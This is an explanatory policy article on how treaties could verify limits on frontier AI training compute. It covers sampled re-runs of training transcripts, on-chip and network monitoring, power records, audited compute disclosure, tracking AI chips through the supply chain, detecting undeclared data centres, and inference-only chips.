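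An inspector can't reconstruct the developer's data from the hashes. The hashes also prevent the developer from rewriting a transcript after learning which segments the inspector has picked, because the new version wouldn't match the original hash. If the trusted cluster works as intended, only the results of the checks leave it. A government that doesn't want foreigners in its data centres could instead remove the storage drives and send the selected chips out.

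### How many checks are enough

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors have to rely on samples. Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments in a transcript is false. A random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − *f*, so the probability that *k* independent checks find at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same chance takes 29 checks if 10% are false and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. If a small fraction *f* is false, it takes roughly 3 / *f* checks, regardless of the run's length.

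A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 30,000 H100s over 48 days might save 10,000 checkpoints, one every seven minutes. If inspectors rerun the training between checkpoints for 300 of these segments, they repeat 3% of the run, or 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 43 days for that at 40% utilisation. With 100,000 checkpoints, each segment is a tenth as long, and 300 checks take only about four days. But Shavit notes that each checkpoint may fill terabytes. At two terabytes each, the developer would have to store 200 petabytes until the inspectors finished.

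If all 300 segments pass, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the transcript is false, which for this run means less than 5 × 10^23 FLOP. This assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposes it only half the time, 300 checks give 78% confidence, and the inspector needs about 600 for 95%.

A developer won't voluntarily hand over a transcript for a secret run, so the inspector first has to find a chip that took part. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is the share of the owner's chips that took part, multiplied by the chance that such a chip saved at least one snapshot. If chips save snapshots at random times, on average once every ten days, a chip that spends 30 days on the run has a 95% chance of saving at least one.

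Shavit applies this to an owner of 100,000 H100s and a limit of about 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end. With a limit slightly above 10^26 FLOP, they would need to examine only 60. Both figures assume a run at least twice as large as the limit, because a snapshot taken before the run crossed the limit isn't evidence of a violation.

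On the same assumptions, the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP would require about 7,700 inspections a year at this owner's sites. Its monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP would require about 770,000 a year, or nearly eight per chip. Random inspection is therefore practical only for finding frontier-sized runs.

Shavit imagined a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each can examine 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate grows in proportion to the world's computing power, so a treaty body would have to keep hiring as companies built more data centres.

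### What researchers have built since 2023

Nobody has put the whole scheme into operation. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level methods in April 2026 and found no system that could, at a reasonable cost, prove how a developer trained a frontier model.

The hardest part is showing that a transcript is genuine. Shavit wanted a method that almost always accepts an honest transcript, that inspectors can run quickly, and that a dishonest developer could fool only with an impractical amount of computing. The methods available in 2023 came from research on proving who owns a model. They had no mathematical guarantee, and other researchers had already found weaknesses in the original version. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone check a computation without seeing its inputs, would avoid re-running anything, but Shavit judged them too inefficient for frontier training.

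Shavit suggests that developers record hashes of their data and settings before training starts, which would make it much harder to invent a false history afterwards. This suits pre-training, where the developer has the data in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data as it goes, so the developer can't hash that data beforehand, a limitation that matters more now than it did in 2023.

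Another obstacle is that small differences in how chips calculate add up, so even an honest re-run drifts from the original and the inspector has to allow a margin of error. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) identifies differences between types of chip as a key reason auditors can't replicate a run exactly, and proposes a way to control them. The method would help a treaty body whose trusted cluster used different chips from the developer's.

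Checking that a developer has reported all its training runs is also an unsolved problem, since a transcript can be accurate about one run and leave out another. Open questions at the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*, a research meeting, included how to detect large unreported training runs and how to count compute when one model generates data for the next.

### Six layers of evidence

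Each step in Shavit's scheme depends on the earlier ones, so a flaw in the firmware would undermine every step after it. Baker and colleagues recommend building several systems in parallel, each of which could verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

They describe six layers. Three of them are technical:

- security features inside the AI chips, which record what the chips do;
- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange;
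- sensors that measure physical signs of activity such as power use, combined with re-running samples of the declared work.

The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

These layers have different weak points. A government that distrusts a chip because a company in the rival country designed it can still trust a power meter that its own engineers built. An engineer who knows about a secret training run can report it even if every instrument has failed.

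Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of missing a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.5^6, or 1.6%. But suppose there is also a 5% chance of a common failure that disables all of them, such as a government controlling both the equipment and the staff. The chance that all six miss the violation is then about 6.5%, and adding more layers could not bring it below 5%. The figures are invented, but they show why six versions of the same chip feature would be much less useful than a mixture of machines and people.

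More layers also produce more false alarms. If each layer gives a false alarm in one year out of 20, at least one of the six will do so in about a quarter of all years. The parties would have to decide in advance what to do when one layer indicates a violation and the others don't.

The verification layers that rely on people could start soonest because they need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. Intelligence agencies can operate without the other side's consent, but third countries may find the agencies' conclusions hard to check.

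Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible way to address every practical problem they identified. But they expect that a cheater could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their working paper had not been peer reviewed, and it covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, so even all the layers together might miss a run slightly above the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

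### Checks built into the chip

The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for monitoring but the weakest against a determined cheat, because Nvidia designed them to find software faults. Another design would scatter thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each block would have about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

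*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system called flexHEG. As Al Ramiah and colleagues describe it, each AI chip would sit in a sealed box with a small supervising processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. Breaking into the box would erase its secret keys and perhaps permanently disable the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building the processor into new hardware and adding it to existing hardware.

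An inspector couldn't tell from a count of operations alone whether a chip had trained a model or served customers. The supervising processor would also have access to the data, so it could link operations to a particular training run without counting them twice, keep hashes of the training data, and produce a record that inspectors could verify. It could even help a developer prove that its chips had not run a particular computation, by accounting for all the operations they performed.

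Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they warn that early versions may have to compromise on security. According to Ansari, no one has manufactured the security blocks or flexHEG, or tested them against physical attack. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip methods, and that wide deployment would take another four years. If work began now, inspectors could not rely on these methods until between 2032 and 2034.

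Governments would also have to trust whoever made the chips. Baker and colleagues describe verifying that a finished chip matches its published design as an open problem. Open designs for security components help, because a suspicious government can at least study the plans.

Ansari argues that such hardware doesn't need to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence. Even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, and an inspector would need to find only one altered chip to expose the tampering. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture is a more serious worry, since it could affect every chip in a production run.

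Secure enclaves, the protected areas in which auditors have run confidential tests, are more developed. But *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes another way to check language-model services confidentially, puts the overhead of enclaves on H100s at about 20%. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues reported that enclaves on AI chips did not yet work across several chips, as frontier training requires, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would support this.

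### Network and power measurements

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes a scheme that taps the cables between chips, which are easier to reach than the circuits inside the chips. The taps record evidence of what ran on the owner's hardware. The owner stores the recordings and gives the inspector only signed hashes.

Later, the inspector selects a random sample of the recordings, which the owner has to enter into a secure environment. The environment releases only a report, in a format both sides agreed in advance. Several different kinds of computer repeat the calculations, so neither side has to trust any one of them. The equipment is air-gapped (cut off from outside networks) to protect the owner's secrets.

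The sampling resembles Shavit's, but the evidence comes from outside the chip, which makes taps attractive for the many chips already in use. Baker and colleagues think some versions could work with existing hardware, although the strongest would need redesigned equipment around the chip.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also relies on recorded traffic, and aims to let an owner show that no undeclared jobs ran on a cluster. Other tests would have to establish whether the declared jobs complied with the rules. Baker and colleagues say no one has yet solved the problem of using all the data that passed between the chips to prove that a cluster ran only the job its owner claimed. Engineers also still have to design suitable taps or identify existing ones.

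Power meters are cruder. They can show roughly how heavily a site used its chips, and inspectors can compare that with the declared jobs. If the meters indicate 30 days of full use and the declared jobs account for only 27, three days of use are unaccounted for. On 30,000 H100s, those three days amount to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is three times the MIRI cap but less than a third of the EU's threshold.

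Comparing metered power use with declared jobs requires a good estimate of how much power each job should have used, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. Power meters alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm.

### Telling training from inference

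Enforcing a cap on training requires a way to tell training from ordinary service to customers. Researchers have trained software to do this from measurements such as power use, network traffic and memory activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in identifying AI training across ten model designs, using data from an MIT computing centre.

Even with that accuracy, most flags can be wrong when training runs are rare. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, ten of which are training, and the software correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It will flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about 50 of the others, so roughly five in six flags will be wrong. This is acceptable if a flag only leads to a closer look. The 95% figure also comes from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software on users who try to mislead it.

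Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because each attempt at a task is inference until the developer uses its score to adjust the model's parameters. An inspector may therefore need to know how the developer used the output, which power readings can't show.

Governments could try to make training impractical instead of detecting it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, suggests replacing the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with connections that carry about 100 megabytes a second. The parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take up 200 gigabytes. Sending them would take half a second on the fast cables and more than half an hour on the slow ones. Text answers need very little bandwidth, so customers might hardly notice the change.

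Requiring slow cables is appealing as an emergency measure because an inspector can check a cable more easily than a training transcript. However, new training methods need less communication. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it was unclear whether these methods could keep up with the frontier. For now, slow cables would probably delay a frontier run considerably, but they wouldn't prove that no training had taken place.

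### How ready the methods are

Ansari rates proposals as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or speculative. "Near-term" proposals need more engineering but no basic research, while those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are present, and whether anyone has tampered with them | Deployable |
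| Cloud companies' records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Deployable |
| Power monitoring | How hard a site is working | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like training | Deployable with cooperative users; near-term otherwise |
| Secure enclaves | That declared code ran on declared data | Requires R&D for treaty use |
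| On-chip counting | How many operations a chip performed | Requires R&D |
| flexHEG | What a chip computed, and under what rules | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | That a declared run produced a given model | Requires R&D |

Most of the methods that would best suit a treaty are at the bottom of the table. Ansari's core methods for a multilateral agreement include on-chip counting, proof of training, flexHEG and physical inspection. Of these four, only physical inspection is ready. Cloud records are much more useful to a national regulator, which can demand them by law, than to a foreign government that suspects the cloud company of helping to hide something.

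These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and Ansari acknowledges that chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. Others are more optimistic. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things governments can verify now or in the near future. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds that workable approaches exist, and expects research to reduce their cost and the security concerns they raise.

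Much of the disagreement comes from treating the amount of compute and its allocation as one question. Inspectors can already measure the amount of compute at a declared facility by counting chips. Researchers still need to find a way to verify how the owner allocates it when both the owner and its government may be lying. Governments could speed up this research by funding it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for the United States to do so now, though they aren't certain that slowing AI would be worthwhile.

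### Verified disclosure by companies

A simpler check could begin inside companies while that research continues. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed that frontier developers regularly report how they divide their compute and have outside auditors verify the figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues with "medium" confidence that almost any plan to slow AI needs these verified reports, unless it switches off the chips. For example, if a company needs approval before a large training run, someone has to check that its other chips aren't running one without approval.

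The auditors would have to verify that the compute they can see is divided as reported and that the company has no other compute. Lifland also wants to slow research on better algorithms, because delaying only the training runs would let unused improvements pile up. A company could then make a sudden leap once it was allowed to train. A limit on research compute might prevent this, unlike a cap on individual runs.

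*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a procedure for checking how a company uses its chips. The company logs every job, with the type of chip, the hours used, the person or account responsible and, depending on the job, the model, code or data. It converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI software and human reviewers then separate work that could make AI more capable from everything else. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor verifies them.

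In Dean and Larsen's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, so it counts towards capabilities as well. The rest goes to safeguards and other research or stands idle. A rule to slow development would cut the capabilities share from 66% to 20% and raise the share serving customers to 51%. The company would keep its chips and could earn more from them, which might make such a rule easier to accept than a shutdown.

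The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that category actually went to capabilities research, the earlier formula gives a 96% chance that the sample would include at least one such project. If the true figure were 1%, the chance would be only 26%.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% despite these incentives. This figure is an estimate, so a trial might produce a different one.

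The system depends on logs that cover all the relevant compute, a fair way to compare different chips, and a workable boundary between capabilities research and other work. Dean and Larsen admit this boundary is hard to define precisely. They also want companies to face real liability for false figures, for instance by including the figures in financial disclosures.

Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. If the error is six percentage points, a company that reports using 20% of its compute for capabilities research might be using anywhere from 14% to 26%. An auditor could still easily tell that the share had fallen from 66%.

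The same error is much too large for enforcing a cap on individual training runs. A company with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year, and 6% of that is 7.6 × 10^25, enough to train seven models at the EU's threshold of 10^25. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay about the MIRI verification scheme, likewise predicts that aggregate figures, such as the split between training and inference, won't be enough to catch covert development, and concludes that inspectors need evidence about individual jobs.

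Verified disclosure is therefore better suited to slowing an industry under one government than to proving to a rival that no forbidden run took place. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting limits in the United States and making them international if feasible. Starting domestically would give companies and auditors practice in keeping the complete logs that treaty inspectors would also need. A rival government would still want a second source of evidence that the company doesn't control, such as network taps, before relying on those logs.

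## Tracking AI chips and finding undeclared data centres

All these checks work only if inspectors know where the data centre is. If a government declares 90 large sites and hides 10 more, inspectors will learn nothing about the hidden sites from even perfect records of the declared ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten published *How to Catch a GPU* in July 2026 mainly to address this problem. They divide the enforcement of a compute threshold into three sub-problems: ensuring that monitored data centres follow the rules, ensuring that newly made chips go only to those data centres, and finding any existing chips that nobody is monitoring.

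They sorted the policies in eight proposals under these headings and found that most of the attention had gone to data centres already under monitoring, but they expect an agreement to fail elsewhere first. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones from the factory are possible at any threshold, but smaller hidden sites are harder to find. However, if every new chip goes to a monitored site, the search for hidden chips only has to succeed once, when the agreement begins.

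### Few companies can make an AI chip

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Making them requires lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it gets their mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the machines ship in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so they would be hard to smuggle.

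TSMC, in Taiwan, uses ASML's machines to make almost all advanced logic chips, the part of an AI chip that does the calculations. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the logic. Advanced packaging then joins the two into a working processor, and TSMC does about 90% of this packaging too, according to *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026).

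Packaging and memory plants are probably the best places to count AI chips. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Most of the output of an advanced packaging line therefore goes into AI chips. At a logic factory, inspectors would have to separate the small share meant for AI chips from silicon for phones, laptops and other products.

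Inspectors could also compare one plant's figures with another's. An H100 contains five working stacks of memory. If the memory makers shipped 5.5 million stacks for H100s and the packaging plants reported one million finished chips, half a million stacks would be unaccounted for, enough for another 100,000 chips. Real figures wouldn't match exactly, since some parts fail testing, but a government that wanted to hide chips would have to falsify the records of several companies in different countries.

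Chip tracking only works while the industry stays concentrated. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers it unlikely that anyone will soon find a way to make AI chips without enormous factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. It might become possible if the threshold fell far enough for simpler chips to matter, but the factory would still be easier to spot than the data centres it supplied.

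China is the most likely exception, because it is trying to build its own supply chain. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs components from abroad. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said that Nvidia's H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China did not plan to make one as good for another two years. That lag gives a registry time to start with TSMC, but it would still need inspectors in Chinese factories, because a state can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

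### Following a chip from the factory

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of AI chips from the manufacture of their logic and memory through testing, packaging, assembly and sale, until they reached a declared facility. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could monitor it.

Each state would give the treaty's technical body a register of its chip clusters, listing the location, type, number and connections of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. The state would update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval, and inspectors could watch the move. If a state spread its chips over too many places to monitor, the technical body could tell it to consolidate them.

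Broken chips would stay on the register as working chips until the technical body certified their destruction. Otherwise an owner could report 5,000 working chips as scrap and use them elsewhere. With more than 20 million AI chips in the world, even a 3% annual failure rate would take 600,000 chips out of service each year, several times as many as a frontier training run needs.

The parties could normally sell chips to one another, as long as the technical body tracked them. Sales of manufacturing equipment would need approval from both the United States and China. The stricter rule for equipment is sensible because a state that left the treaty could keep making chips in its factories for years.

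A register records where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Timing replies to several servers narrows the area. This could show that a chip sold to a company in Norway had not gone to another continent, but it wouldn't identify the building.

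The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, wants the United States to require location verification on advanced AI chips, mainly to strengthen export controls. Scher and colleagues expect these checks to work better against smugglers than against governments. Current chips would need new firmware, which owners could refuse to install, and the chips' security would probably not withstand an attack by a government. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling the location software with essential security updates to encourage ordinary owners to install it.

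Location checks would be more useful alongside a complete register of chips and their owners. If a registered chip stopped responding, inspectors would have a reason to visit its owner, but nobody would notice a missing response from an unregistered chip.

### 20 million chips already sold

A register of new chips omits those that companies have already bought, which *The Closing Window* describes as much harder to track. New production may eventually far exceed the existing stock, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total.

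Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

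This limit is very generous. A million chips with the performance of H100s, running at 40% utilisation, would reach 10^27 FLOP in 29 days, and no current proposal sets a cap above 10^27 FLOP. But they would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so they would probably be easier to hide across a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each than in one building.

An inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. In a separate project, Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify data centres that hold three million frontier AI chips, about 15% of the world's total. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with legal powers should be able to find many more.

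Financial records would help a lot in tracking chips bought by companies. Nautilus quotes Fithian's example of a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment and reports it to the American tax authorities, because otherwise it would lose a large deduction. Scher and colleagues would also collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies, and let foreign inspectors check samples of them. A rival government would trust these records less, since a state that wanted to hide chips might also control the tax office.

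Records of smuggled chips are less reliable. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, a range that shows how uncertain the figure is. Under the draft, authorities would monitor repair shops and resellers and run undercover operations against smugglers. Those operations are expected to stay within national borders, because foreign agents posing as chip dealers would raise sovereignty problems.

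### The 16-chip rule

Scher and colleagues rely on their ban on undeclared clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents to bring existing chips under control. The number of H100-equivalents in a mixture of chips is the number of H100s that would have the same performance. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in the same building, as would a single GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized Nvidia machine.

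The rule would let owners keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was and accept monitoring, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Governments could offer cheap electricity or buy the chips. If American owners refused, the US government could take their property for public use, but would have to compensate them.

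The limit of 16 is a compromise, low enough to make reaching the draft's training cap impractical but high enough to spare nearly all individual owners. Scher and colleagues concede that it will be hard to enforce. They think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably also fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to police, though they say it may eventually have to fall to eight.

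The draft is inconsistent about how quickly states would have to comply. Its article on chip consolidation allows 120 days for every cluster above the limit. A schedule in the appendix instead has authorities register clusters of 10,000 or more chips on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10, clusters of 100 by day 100 and clusters of 16 in the second year. The appendix is more realistic. The draft gives the time needed to reach the cap as 12 days for a cluster of 1,000 chips, 117 days for 100 and two years for 16, so authorities who kept to the schedule would find most clusters shortly before they could finish a banned run.

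### What outsiders can see at each size

Most large data centres can be identified by their cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates with the time each site would need for a training run, calculated with the hardware formula at 40% utilisation. It assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. The power figure for 100,000 chips is scaled up from their estimate for 10,000.

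| H100-equivalents | Power | Visibility from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar cooling to a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

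A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, but it produces so much heat that it usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with a row of towers therefore stands out in a satellite image.

A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on supermarkets and mid-size offices, and one with 100 needs only a few ordinary air-conditioning units. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but even those show only the outside of the building.

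The evidence for a detection limit of 10,000 chips is thin. It comes from one open-source analysis that used software to search satellite images for data centres. The software found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 MW, and missed all four below that level. Koopmanschap and Barten say the analysis shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but doesn't establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

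Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult for a state to conceal a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, near the limit of detection, could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. That run would reach the EU's threshold and the level at which *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence, and it would be ten times the MIRI cap. A site with 1,000 could reach the MIRI cap in the same time, and a satellite would probably miss it. The cap of 10^27 FLOP in the other two proposals is much easier to enforce, because a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need nearly eight years to reach it.

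Satellites can do least to enforce the lowest cap, which MIRI considers necessary for safety. *A Narrow Path* has a similar problem. Its ban on computing speed starts at the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, and outsiders have a reasonable chance of finding a site that large. But its licensing requirement starts at 100, which fit in a container.

Better training methods would make even the higher caps harder to enforce. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a site with 1,000 chips could do in just over two years what takes 10,000 chips now. Treaty members that relied on finding sites with 10,000 chips would then have to find sites with 1,000 to get the same protection.

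### Power records, intelligence and people

Electricity records are another way to look for undeclared data centres. A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less when people go home. A steady load of 10 MW stands out in a utility's records, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all aluminium smelters, if necessary, to check that none has been turned into a data centre.

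Inspecting every data centre may be feasible for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many sites in China. If one team could visit 50 sites a year, 27 teams could visit them all in a year. The same study estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, which would take up to 600 teams. A hidden data centre of about 0.1 MW could also pass for an ordinary business, because millions of American businesses use about as much electricity.

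Power records are also less useful against governments. A foreign inspector can see them only if the utility cooperates, and a secret site could generate its own electricity. But where records are available, inspectors can combine them with satellite images to identify sites worth visiting, such as a warehouse that looks ordinary from above but draws as much power as a steelworks.

Intelligence services can observe a country by satellite without its permission, but they need access to its airspace to use aircraft. Intercepting communications may reveal little about a training run, because most of the traffic passes between chips inside the building. Sensors that detect vibration or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the site, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. They might be most useful for underground sites, which satellites can't see.

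The people a secret data centre needs, including researchers, electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers, may be harder to hide than its machines. As an invented example, if each person who knows about a site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. A government could lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families, but the comparison suggests that whistleblower programmes, like satellites, work best on large sites.

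Scher and colleagues want governments to gather intelligence on each other's computing sites before a treaty enters into force, so that they can check the first declarations against it. They think large secret state-run sites probably don't exist yet. If so, starting early would help, because a new construction project is easier to spot than a site that has been running quietly for years.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic searches. This gap is important because the government under suspicion controls many of the best search tools, including tax records, utility data and police powers.

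### Training spread over many sites

The table assumes that all the chips for a training run are in one place. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each have the same total computing power as one site with 10,000, but each would be much harder to find. *The Closing Window* therefore lists distributed training among the developments through which governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI.

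A cheat that spreads its chips across more sites needs more deliveries and more staff, which gives people more chances to notice. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding each of ten sites, and the chances are independent, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. A single large site would be safer for the cheat if inspectors had less than a 40% chance of finding it. Finding one site might also lead inspectors to the others through shared suppliers, owners or network connections.

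Inspectors lose this advantage when each site is small enough to be legal. The MIRI draft would allow clusters of 16 H100s, so 10,000 chips could be split among 625 of them, and an inspector who found one would have found nothing illegal unless it was working with the others. The draft's limits on network speed and memory are meant to prevent this. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the 1,280 gigabytes allowed would hold a model of roughly 80 billion parameters. That would exclude many large models for now, but not the models of up to 10 billion parameters that start-ups have already trained across continents.

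It is still unclear whether distributed methods can keep up with the frontier. If they can, satellites and power records will be much less useful, and inspectors will have to rely more on sales records, informants and the register. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if training kept getting more efficient. They doubt that governments could monitor all these computers, and think it would be wrong to try. This is one of their main arguments for restricting research.

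### Chips that can only run models

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips would run existing models but be impractical for training new ones. Nautilus reports that the pause might last ten years, with both the United States and China taking part.

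States would first have to register existing training-capable chips and check that nobody was using them for forbidden training. As factories produced more inference-only chips, owners would phase out the training-capable ones. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen write in Mint that some training-capable chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would declare their work and do it openly.

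The strongest version of an inference-only chip has the parameters of one approved model built into its circuits, so it can't train that model further. A weaker version would remain programmable but lack certain operations needed for training. It would be harder to trust, because training and inference both consist largely of multiplying and adding numbers, and an owner might find a way to train with the remaining operations.

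Companies and researchers are already working on chips built for one model. The start-up Taalas claims that it can begin shipping cards about two months after it receives a new model's parameters, according to the newsletter aicentral. Only two of the chip's roughly 100 layers of metal wiring have to change for each model. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by a group of mostly Chinese researchers, proposes a similar approach to save energy. Such chips have had limited commercial appeal because developers often replace their best models. During a pause, the chips would stay useful for longer.

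If the plan worked, inspectors wouldn't have to work out whether a data centre with these chips was training a model or serving customers, which is one of the most awkward jobs in verification. The chips could only be used to serve customers. An undeclared site full of them would also matter much less.

Ending the production of training-capable chips would also stop countries from adding compute during a pause, which a treaty that only registers chips would not do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two countries that both keep adding compute. The more compute a country has, the sooner it can reach the frontier if it secretly resumes development, and the less time the other has to notice. In one example, a country six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

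But the proposal does little about the chips already in use, especially at first. The 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count can presumably all train models, and a hidden cluster of them would be just as dangerous after the factories changed over. Inspectors would still need the registry, and they would still have to search for secret sites and monitor declared ones. The article in Mint acknowledges that countries might not sustain a pause without a comprehensive enough census of existing chips.

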